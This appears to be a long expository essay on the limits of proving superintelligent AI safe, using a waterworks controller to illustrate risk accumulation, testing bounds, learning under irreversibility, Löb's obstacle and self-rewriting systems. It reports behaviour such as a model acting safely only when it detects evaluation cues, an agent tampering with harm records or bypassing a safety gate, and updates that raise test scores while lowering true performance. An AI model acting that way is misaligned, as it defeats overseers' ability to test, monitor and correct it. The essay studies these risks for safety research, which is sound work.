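### Small risks that add up

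Even when a small error rate is estimated reliably, the total risk can be large if the system makes many decisions. Suppose each decision has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through a million decisions without a disaster is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

If the superintelligence at the waterworks makes a decision every five minutes, it will make a million decisions in nine and a half years. To keep the total risk below 1% over that time, the risk per decision would have to be about one in a hundred million.

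The 63% figure depends on the failures being independent. Suppose instead there is a one in a million chance that the controller has a fatal flaw, and that otherwise it never fails. The first decision is just as risky as before, but the risk over a million decisions is still only one in a million. Real systems probably have both kinds of risk. Sensor faults may occur at random, while a mistake in the world model is present or absent from the start.

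Stopping early also limits the total risk. If each decision carries an independent risk of one in a million, a controller that stops after 10,000 decisions has a total risk of about 1%. This is one argument for the counter that Melo and colleagues propose. But the city still needs water after the controller stops, and if an identical controller takes over, the risk continues to accumulate.

### The "perpetual safety machine"

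Yampolskiy argues that permanent control is impossible because risk accumulates. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the argument he made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system kept improving, modified itself and dealt with malicious people. He argues that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

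The comparison with perpetual motion is weak because no known law rules out permanent safety the way the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines. The tank's shield is a small example of permanent safety within its world model. A system can also be safe with bugs in its software, as long as they can't cause a disaster that the rest of the system doesn't prevent. A bug in the controller's display, for example, might never affect a valve.

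The argument is stronger if we read it as a claim about error rates. If the risk per decision never falls below some fixed level above zero, and the system keeps making decisions for ever, a disaster is certain eventually. But this doesn't follow if the risk keeps falling towards zero. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks add up to 1 in 500, so the total risk never exceeds 0.2%, however long the system runs.

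If the risk of failure at each step is below 100% and the risks have a finite sum, the chance of never failing stays above zero. A risk that falls too slowly doesn't meet this condition. If it were 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 1 in 2,000 in the second, 1 in 3,000 in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit, and failure would eventually be certain. However, the chance of failure would take about 10³⁰¹ years to reach 50%, so a risk that makes failure certain eventually can still be too small to worry about.

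Reducing the error rate may make a system less useful. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a gate that classifies proposed changes to an AI system by their measurable features. If safe and harmful changes have similar features, the gate can let through fewer harmful ones only by rejecting more safe ones.

In one calculation, a classifier scores harmful and safe changes, and the two sets of scores follow overlapping bell curves with centres one standard deviation apart. If the classifier accepts only one in a million harmful changes, it accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe avoids this trade-off and, according to Scrivens, accepts about 500,000 in a million safe changes. The comparison depends heavily on how much the curves overlap. If their centres were three standard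 deviations apart, the classifier would accept about 40,000 in a million safe changes by the same formula.

Yampolskiy's point about second chances remains a serious difficulty, because error rates usually fall as people learn from failures, and nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Koçak and colleagues find that one of his main disagreements with the AI researcher Yann LeCun is over whether failures are recoverable. LeCun expects people to keep developing countermeasures as AI advances. Engineers can use small, recoverable failures to help prevent later ones, but if the first serious failure is final, they need strong evidence before it happens.

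That evidence would be hard to get from testing alone. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a hundred million per decision, we would need to observe about 300 million independent decisions without a disaster. At one decision every five minutes, a single waterworks would take nearly 3,000 years to make that many. A thousand waterworks could do it in three years, but their customers would bear the risk during the test.

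A proof that covers every decision at once avoids this wait. The remaining risk is that the specification or the world model is wrong, and repeating a decision doesn't increase that risk while conditions stay the same. But the pipes will age and the city will grow, so a world model that was accurate when engineers completed the proof may become wrong.

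## What changes when the system learns from experience?

A superintelligence would probably keep learning while it worked, so its behaviour next year would depend on data that nobody has seen yet. This makes it harder to check, but it doesn't create a new kind of undecidability. Suppose we put the waterworks controller's learning algorithm, its starting settings, a year of sensor readings and any random numbers the algorithm uses into one file. That file is an ordinary program with no input, and the halting problem and Rice's theorem already cover such programs.

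Some questions about learning are undecidable. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a proof that no program can determine, for every learning algorithm, whether it always underfits a set of data, or fails to capture the patterns in it. This is the familiar kind of limit, which rules out a single method that works for all programs. Learning adds a new difficulty, because the engineers who check a learner don't have the future readings it will learn from.

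### A model of a learner

Let sₜ be everything the system retains at step t, such as the weights of a neural network and any stored memories. The system chooses an action by some rule A, so aₜ = A(sₜ). New data dₜ₊₁ then arrive, and the update rule U turns the present version and the new data into the next version:

sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, dₜ₊₁)

For example, a simple controller might estimate how much chlorine the water loses on its way to customers. Each day it takes 90% of its old estimate and adds 10% of the latest measurement. If the old estimate is 1 milligram per litre and the measurement is 2, the new estimate is 1.1. The controller then adds enough chlorine to leave 1 milligram per litre at the tap after the estimated loss.

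Engineers can know both rules completely and still not know what dose the controller will choose next August, because they don't know how hot August will be. For a large neural network, they may also be unable to say what behaviour the system would learn from a hot August without running the training. The system's behaviour also affects its later data, so a controller that stops using a pump gets no more evidence about whether the pump works. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, describe this as a circular dependency, because what a system learns depends on the situations it meets, which depend on what it has already learned.

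A learning system can sometimes be proved safe even when its future data are unknown. The estimate of chlorine loss starts between 0 and 2. If every measurement also lies in that range, the estimate always stays there, because the average of two numbers in the range is also in the range. The dose therefore never exceeds 3 milligrams per litre, and this limit is an invariant because it holds for every possible stream of measurements between 0 and 2.

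### The same record, two futures

Without a proof of this kind, people have to rely on the system's record. Suppose a controller has made 10,000 safe decisions. That record fits a program that will always make safe decisions, but it also fits one that makes the same 10,000 decisions and then poisons the water. A longer record would rule out the second program, but not a similar one that waits longer.

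Brcic and Yampolskiy classify this as a limit of induction, or reasoning from finite experience, rather than a limit of deduction like the halting problem. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. A system or an engineer can therefore learn from the past only by assuming that some futures are more likely than others.

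Gumbau Mezquita states the problem as a theorem about testing. At stage t, testers try the inputs 0 through t. The version of the system at that stage answers all of these correctly and every later input wrongly, so each version passes its test but would fail on the next input. The same construction defeats any method that checks a finite set of inputs, chosen by a known schedule, and accepts a system that gets them all right.

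The construction is contrived, and Gumbau Mezquita doesn't suggest it is likely to arise by accident. The versions don't learn from data, because they follow a plan that depends on knowing the tests in advance. A checker that read their code could find the instruction to fail outside the tests. Testers could also catch most versions by choosing inputs at random from those the system will meet in use, since each version is wrong about every input above t.

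### What a clean record is worth

Random tests allow a statistical guarantee. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% if p is greater than about 3/n. So engineers who see no failures in 10,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of trials without a failure needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. It requires the trials to be independent and drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate.

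A learner changes from trial to trial. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes and updates itself once a day, each version makes only 288 decisions. A day without failures shows, with 95% confidence, that this version's failure rate was below about 1%, but the evidence has to be collected again for the next version.

The longer record is still evidence about the average failure rate. If the versions have failure rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance that they all succeed is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is below 5% if the rates add up to 3 or more. So 10,000 decisions without a failure show that the average failure rate over that period was probably below 0.0003. They don't give an upper limit for the next version's rate. To get one, engineers would have to assume that an update changes the failure rate only slightly, or stop the system from learning while they test and use it.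 Even if they stop the learning, the city can still change around the system.

Memory also affects what an AI agent's test record proves. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Suppose there are four stages, and the agent fails all ten tests of each. Developers want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task after release. The tests justify allowing it 169 attempts at individual stages if each failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure.

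Even those figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a transport assumption. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of passing a stage is never higher after release than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this, and an agent that improves with practice would violate it.

The rarity of the harm also matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change our beliefs. If we are unsure whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200, 138 clean answers halve the odds of the higher rate. If the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, even 520 clean answers reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. Kaur concludes that tests are good evidence about common harms, but that no practical number of passive tests can provide much evidence about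 very rare ones. The disasters people worry about most from a superintelligence may be among those very rare harms.

### Goals that nobody can guarantee to learn

A learner might try to discover how to stay safe. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove a limit on this for goals in linear temporal logic, a language for rules that use words such as "always" and "eventually". They require a method that, with high probability, learns behaviour nearly as good as the best possible. The same method must work in every environment, but the number of trials may depend on the environment's size and on the required accuracy and confidence.

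In the central example, a controller must press one of two unlabelled switches at every step. Each press of the good switch has a small chance, p, of making a reservoir permanently clean, and each press of the bad one has the same chance of permanently contaminating it. Otherwise nothing happens. The two possible worlds differ in which switch is good, and the controller doesn't know which world it is in. It can practise on a copy of the reservoir, which it can reset.

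If the goal is "never contaminate the reservoir", the best behaviour is to press only the good switch, which always succeeds. But the controller can't tell the switches apart until something happens. If p is one in a million, 10,000 practice presses have only about a 1% chance of revealing anything. If they reveal nothing, the controller has to guess, and a wrong guess makes eventual contamination certain. More practice would help in this case, but for any fixed number of presses, p can be so small that they will probably reveal nothing.

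The difficulty goes away if the goal covers a limited period. Over the next 100 steps, pressing the bad switch has only a 0.01% chance of contaminating the reservoir, so a wrong guess hardly matters. Yang and colleagues prove that a temporal-logic goal is learnable with their guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the system has met it. Goals that use "never" or "eventually" usually don't meet this condition.

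The theorem assumes that the learner knows nothing about the probabilities in its environment. Engineers who know that p is at least 1 in 1,000 can work out how much practice is enough, though by Yang and colleagues' formula, 95% confidence requires at least 2,300 presses. Similarly, the water tank's shield could enforce "never overflow" because its designers already knew the maximum flow.

### Learning when mistakes are final

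The controller in that example could reset the reservoir after a mistake, but a city can't reset its water supply. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Most algorithms in effect try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. If some untried actions are disastrous and nothing distinguishes them from safe ones in advance, a learner can't find out which they are without causing a disaster.

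Plaut and colleagues therefore let the learner ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. They assume throughout that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. They compare the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period with the mentor's. The usual standard in learning theory, that the average loss per step should approach zero, is too weak here because tiny risks at each step can add up to a large total risk.

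Their first theorem shows that, even with the assumption about similar situations, a learner that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty. Their second theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Under both assumptions, an algorithm exists for which the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as the period gets longer. For some classes of behaviour, this holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary.

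*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops the method. The system acts alone when its situation resembles one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

This result is encouraging because it covers unknown data and irreversible harm at once. But the learner becomes only about as safe as its mentor, and a superintelligence might often be in situations where no human knows the safe action. The assumption about similar situations may also fail, for instance if a slightly different chemical in the water reacts dangerously with the usual treatment.

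### When behaviour depends on being tested

More testing doesn't help if a system can tell tests from ordinary use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround the safe bridge. An agent that always avoids lava passes every test, but so does one that avoids it only when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In ordinary use, guardrails are present only half the time.

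Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the system can respond to cues correlated with being tested, and that there are two possible systems that behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. Testers then cannot use the test results to distinguish the two systems, even if they repeat the same tests a million times, because both systems produce exactly the same distribution of results.

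The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro accepts that this is not a universal impossibility result, and supports the assumption with an experiment. After some simple further training, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, complied perfectly when its prompts contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently when prompts with the same meaning lacked them.

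This can happen without any intent to deceive, if the system has learned to rely on a feature that was always present in training. Testers can't tell from the data whether a system is fragile in this way or strategic, because both kinds behave the same during the tests.

Santos-Grueiro also shows how better tests could help. Let I be the information that the cues give about whether the system is being tested. Then the probability of any kind of action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). If tests were exactly like ordinary use, I would be zero and behaviour could not differ.

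The bound is less useful for rare disasters. It guarantees a difference below one in a million only if the cues carry at most 5 × 10⁻¹³ units of information, where a coin toss carries about 0.69. Tests that realistic would be very hard to make for a superintelligence, which might notice differences that its testers had missed. Testers could instead look for evidence inside the system, although Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature corresponds to reliably good behaviour.

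### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

A correction system can estimate the risk of each action before allowing it, instead of predicting what the learner will do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a correction system that considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory starts with a probability, called its prior, and gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the data. Each also predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

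Bengio and colleagues estimate risk by taking the highest of these predictions among the more probable theories. Averaging the predictions isn't safe, because the true theory may be in the minority. To choose which theories to include, they rank them from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.

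Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that a new treatment has a 0.1%, 2% and 50% chance of causing harm, respectively. With α at 5%, the system keeps the first two theories and drops the third, so its estimate is 2%, the higher of the two remaining predictions. Averaging all three predictions, weighted by the theories' probabilities, would give about 0.8%.

Let P be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of error that people will accept. If α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step and for every action.

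1. After each observation, calculate 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. If that theory really generates the data, this number may go up or down, but it is never expected to rise.
2. A positive number that is never expected to rise has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
3. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ × P.
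4. Since α is less than δ × P, the true theory then always stays on the list. The highest prediction on the list is therefore at least as high as the true risk.

The guarantee doesn't require data from an unchanging source, so it can cover a learner whose actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues prove that a single cautious theory is eventually enough if the data come independently from an unchanging source, but the proof doesn't establish how much data that takes.

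The main weakness is the assumption that the true theory is on the original list and has a large enough prior. In the example, α is 5%, so if people accept a 10% chance of error, the true theory's prior must be above 50%. If its prior is instead one in a million and people accept only a 1% chance of error, α must be below one in a hundred million. With α that small, the third theory stays on the list, the estimate rises to 50%, and the waterworks probably can't use the treatment.

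Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in an experiment. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an explosion ended the game if a reward was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. As the agent learned, it changed its choices, which changed the data it collected. Over 10,000 games, a correction system with α near zero rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. Values in between did roughly as well as simple averaging.

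Computing the probabilities exactly would be impractical for a realistic set of theories, so a real system would need approximations. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent might learn to exploit errors in the approximations. It might also tamper with the record of harm. Accurate records can't distinguish the theory "this causes harm" from the theory "this causes recorded harm", because both predict the same data. But the system can keep both theories under consideration, and if tampering counts as harm under the first, a cautious system could block the first attempt at tampering.

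### Limits on the update rule

Engineers can avoid assumptions about future data by limiting what an update may change. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues calculate a region around a network's current weights within which the network always meets a specification. The network can then learn from any data with any algorithm. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the system moves them back to the edge.

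For example, a controller might multiply a sensor reading between 0 and 2 by a single learned weight, w, to set the chlorine dose, which must not exceed 4 milligrams per litre. Any w from 0 to 2 keeps the dose within that limit. If new data lead the learning algorithm to propose 2.3, the system uses 2. Faulty or malicious data could still make the controller choose a bad dose, but never one above the limit.

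For a neural network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest outputs that any weights in the region could produce. The calculation is fast and conservative, but it becomes less precise with each layer. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change.

In tests on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, classifying images and detecting hate speech, the method generally matched or outperformed other ways of preserving earlier skills. It also guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the earlier tasks. But these guarantees cover only average accuracy on data like the original sample, and with 10,000 examples, 95% confidence requires a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. High average accuracy is also not enough to ensure safety, since a waterworks that doses correctly 95% of the time would still be unsafe.

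Anisimov and colleagues adapted the method to systems that learn by trial and error. They list every situation in which some action is unsafe, and allow only weights for which the system chooses a safe action in all of them. This avoids the circular dependency because the guarantee covers the whole list, whichever situations the system meets.

In one experiment, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained on one with different holes. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of its routes across the first lake were still safe, on average. A standard method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60%, and Anisimov and colleagues' method raised it to 100%. The agent learned to cross the new lake under all three methods.

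These were grids of a few dozen squares at most, with a complete list of unsafe moves. The guarantee covers only the holes in the first lake. To protect the agent from the holes in the second, engineers would have to add them to the list and find weights that were safe on both lakes. Each new rule shrinks the region of allowed weights and leaves less room to learn, and eventually no allowed weights may remain. The limit also has to stay in force after every update, which is hard to ensure if the system can rewrite the code that applies it.

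## Can a guarantee survive when the system rewrites itself?

A superintelligence might rewrite its whole program, including the code that limits its updates. The model of a learner still applies if we count the system's entire text, with any data it has stored, as its current version. Let xₜ be that text at step t, and let the update rule Φ turn it into the next version:

xₜ₊₁ = Φ(xₜ)

The rule Φ can be as simple as "run the part of the program that writes a successor, then install the result", so even a system that rewrites its own rewriting code follows a fixed rule.

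A safety guarantee can survive any number of rewrites if it rests on an invariant, a property that engineers prove the first version has and every rewrite preserves. At the waterworks, suppose every order to the tank's valve passes through a shield on a separate computer that no version can alter. Only the shield operates the valve at the start, and no rewrite can change that. If the shield's world model is accurate, the tank therefore cannot overflow, whatever code version 5,000 contains. An invariant is harder to find when safety depends on how the rewritten code itself behaves.

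### Does an update preserve safety?

Gumbau Mezquita proves a limit on predicting this. The theorem treats safety as a property of the function a program computes, and it makes three assumptions about the update rule:

- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.

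Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. Programs that compute the same function have matching successors, so keeping the same status is a property of the function. A program with no output has this property because it is unsafe before and after the update, while a safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it. Since the property holds for some programs but not others, Rice's theorem makes it undecidable.

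Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions in a corollary, but neither follows from the theorem. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if we know that the present one is. The second is that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing, which would make it narrow rather than general.

The paper's example contradicts the claim about the next version. A program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps its answer to input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe can predict that the next one won't be. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present version is safe, which the corollary assumes is known.

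The claim is true for some other update rules. Suppose the update takes the number n that the current version outputs for input 0 and creates a next version that first runs program number n, then answers inputs only if that program halts. Any version that outputs the same number for every input is safe, because it always answers. But the next version is safe only if program n halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every n. A system that is allowed to install any program it writes could produce cases like this, while a system with a more restricted update rule might not.

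A counterexample refutes the claim about systems that keep changing. In it, version 0 outputs 0 for every input, and each update adds 1 to the current version's output. Version t therefore always outputs t, so the behaviour never stops changing. Yet by induction every version answers every input, because version 0 does and each update only adds 1 to an existing answer.

This rule never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem may not cover it, but a small change fixes that. The update could instead add 2 to every answer if the answer to input 0 is even, and otherwise produce a program that runs for ever. This new rule satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, since it turns a program that always outputs 1 into one that never halts. But if version 0 always outputs 0, the later versions output 2, 4, 6 and so on, so "answers every input with an even number" is an invariant.

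The corollary wrongly applies a result about all programs to the versions of one system. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers need a proof only for the versions their own system can rewrite itself into. Pérez-Acle cites a later version of the paper, retitled *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*, which may word the corollary differently. The counterexamples apply to any version of the paper that keeps the claim in this form.

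*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) states the limit more carefully. No certifier can always finish and always be right about the entire future of every system whose individual updates all finish. This is because a system could behave like van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's robot, simulating a program step by step and becoming unsafe if that program halts. Combining several certifiers doesn't help, because together they amount to one program.

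The paper also notes that simulation can check any fixed number of updates, and that its theorem doesn't cover certifiers that may give no verdict, narrower classes of system, or controllers that intervene along the way. Most practical proposals fall under one of these exceptions.

Gumbau Mezquita likewise accepts that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can remove the obstacle, though the system loses some ability to improve. The loss may be small if the restriction covers only the parts that safety depends on. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), whose title uses logicians' symbols for "true at every step" and "a proof exists", recommends building a system so that it has a safety proof before deployment, instead of looking for one afterwards. For a system that rewrites itself, engineers would have to design the update rule and the invariant together.

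A new version could also start work before anyone has finished checking it, leaving the waterworks running on unchecked code in the meantime. Gumbau Mezquita proposes stopping the system until the check is complete. A waterworks could instead keep the old version running, provided that version is still safe under current conditions.

### A gate that accepts every improvement

A self-improving system also needs a gate, a test that decides whether a proposed version is better than the present one. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other proposal. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, and the present version, p, scores 0. The proof uses the same device as the program that defeats fast checkers. A program q runs the gate on the proposal to replace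 p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects, so the gate either accepts a program that is no better than p or rejects one that is better.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They go further by giving the gate a task that seems easier. It must pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any, and it may even read the program that generates the list. But that program can offer a version of q that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of p. If the gate picks q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the gate picks p or nothing, then q outputs 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

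Flipping coins doesn't help either, because an ordinary program could replace a randomised gate just as it could replace Pérez-Acle's randomised checker.

These theorems allow a gate that never accepts a bad change but misses some good ones, such as q. One such gate accepts only changes that come with a proof.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber based a complete design on this idea in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report first issued in 2003. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program and whatever its designers know about the environment. It also has a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes. A part of the program called the proof searcher works systematically through possible proofs. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would increase expected utility, the machine carries out the rewrite.

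A rewrite may change any part of the program. In *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, Schmidhuber points out that it may even destroy the proof searcher. The waterworks machine might prove, for instance, that it would do better to stop looking for further improvements and spend all its computing time on the pumps.

The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal. He adds that if there is no provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. This is true only of rewrites that can be proved useful from the machine's axioms. People could correct a mistaken axiom about the pipes, or have good evidence for an improvement that nobody can prove.

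A useful rewrite isn't necessarily safe. If the utility function counts only the litres delivered per unit of electricity, the machine might prove that it should stop running the chlorine pump. Engineers could also ask for a proof that the rewritten program still meets a safety specification, but both proofs would still depend on the axioms being true of the actual waterworks.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine as elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. Finding long proofs is a smaller obstacle now that AI has helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Romero reported. But before a machine could prove that a new neural network would run the waterworks better, someone would have to describe the city's water use in axioms accurate enough for the proof to hold in the real city.

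### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A subtler obstacle appears when the new version will also make decisions by proof. Suppose version 1 of the controller acts only when a theory, T, proves that the action will never do harm. It is considering whether to install version 2, which is faster and follows the same rule. Version 1 cannot check all of version 2's actions in advance, since version 2 will meet situations that nobody has foreseen. It needs a general argument, such as this one:

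1. Version 2 takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action that version 2 takes is safe.

Version 1 can establish line 1 from version 2's code. But if T is sound, it cannot prove line 2 for every action, even though version 1 already relies on T for its own decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, and named it after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

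Löb's theorem applies to any theory T strong enough to formalize reasoning about programs and proofs. If T proves the statement "if T proves p, then p is true", then T also proves p itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves p, then p is true".
2. Add the axiom "p is false" to T, and call the enlarged theory T′. Since p is false in T′, T′ proves that T does not prove p.
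3. If T′ contained a contradiction, T could prove p by assuming that p is false and deriving the contradiction. So a proof that T does not prove p amounts to a proof that T′ is consistent, and T′ has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. By the reasoning in step 3, T therefore proves p.

Let p be the statement "adding 100 milligrams of chlorine per litre is safe". If T proved line 2 for this action, by Löb's theorem T would also prove that the dose is safe. The same is true of any other action, so a theory that proved line 2 in general would prove every action safe, including the harmful ones. A sound theory cannot do that, so version 1 cannot complete the argument for version 2.

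T may still be reliable. People who trust T have good grounds for accepting line 2, but they cannot derive it from T alone.

Some rewrites avoid the obstacle. Version 1 could prove that a faster routine for reading sensors always gives the same output as the old one, without proving anything about T. A Gödel machine faces the obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites that the new version will choose by proof.

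The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the wider question of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) connects such questions to the fact that a real agent is part of its environment. The agent has to reason about itself, and its model of the world has to be small enough to fit inside that world.

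### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each successor to use a weaker theory than the version that approves it. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory such as ZF, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent", let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom "T₁ is consistent", and so on. A consistent theory never proves a harmful program harmless, so a version that reasons in T₁ can prove that any program T₀ proves harmless is harmless. It can therefore approve a successor that relies on T₀.

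Each rewrite uses up one level. A system that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a chain of 100 successors in this way, but the last one cannot approve another by the same argument. This limit hardly matters in practice, because a short description can specify a theory with a trillion levels. At one rewrite every five minutes, a trillion levels would last about 9.5 million years.

The solution is less satisfying in principle, because each version must reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor used. A superintelligence that found a good reason to adopt stronger axioms could not use this method to approve a successor that relied on them.

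Another option is to keep the gate outside the part of the system that changes. Every version, however it came about, would have to submit its actions to the same gate, which would allow only actions that T proves safe. Version 1 would then not need to prove anything about version 2. Operators who trust T could conclude that every action is safe, even though T cannot prove its own reliability.

This makes the gate an invariant, with the advantages and drawbacks of a shield. The system could not replace the gate's theory with a better one, and the gate would block safe actions that it could not prove safe in time. The guarantee would fail if any version of the system found a way to bypass the gate.

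*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent might be 99.9% confident that its successor's conclusions about safety are correct, without proving it. Armstrong did not show how an agent could preserve its properties from one version to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected utility.

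An agent that keeps its properties when it rewrites itself is only as safe as those properties. Small doubts about each successor can also add up over a long chain of rewrites.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, gives a more detailed account of how a reasoner might come to trust itself. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, treating each probability as the price of a bet. The algorithm adjusts its prices so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

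A reasoner of this kind learns to give weight to its own future probabilities, roughly because a predictable error in them could be exploited for profit. It also becomes confident that no proof up to a given length will derive a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows very quickly over time. These results hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the learning takes, and the published algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The results show that a form of self-trust is mathematically possible, which is much weaker than a guarantee about the next rewrite of a waterworks controller.

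### Replacing proof with testing

Most self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 don't attempt proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) borrows Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but tests the rewrites by trying them out. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code around it. In every round, it selects some agents as parents, which modify their own code to produce new agents. It adds the promising ones to the archive and discards the rest. Keeping many agents instead of only the current best lets the system explore several lines of development at once.

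The agents cannot change the code that selects parents and maintains the archive, so this outer process is an invariant. As long as no agent can reach that code, engineers can guarantee that every archived agent has gone through the same selection. But the guarantee is only as informative as the tests, and an agent that writes better software is not necessarily safer.

Other systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent does this by "monkey patching", or altering a program's code while it runs. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem.

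The survey also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's value from its whole line of descendants instead of only its own performance. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, where the proof has to account for a rewrite's later consequences. But an estimate based on existing descendants doesn't prove anything about future ones.

Testing can give a guarantee if engineers limit both the length of each test and the number of proposals. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can then run every proposal in full and find an improvement whenever there is one. But the guarantee covers only the test score. They also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

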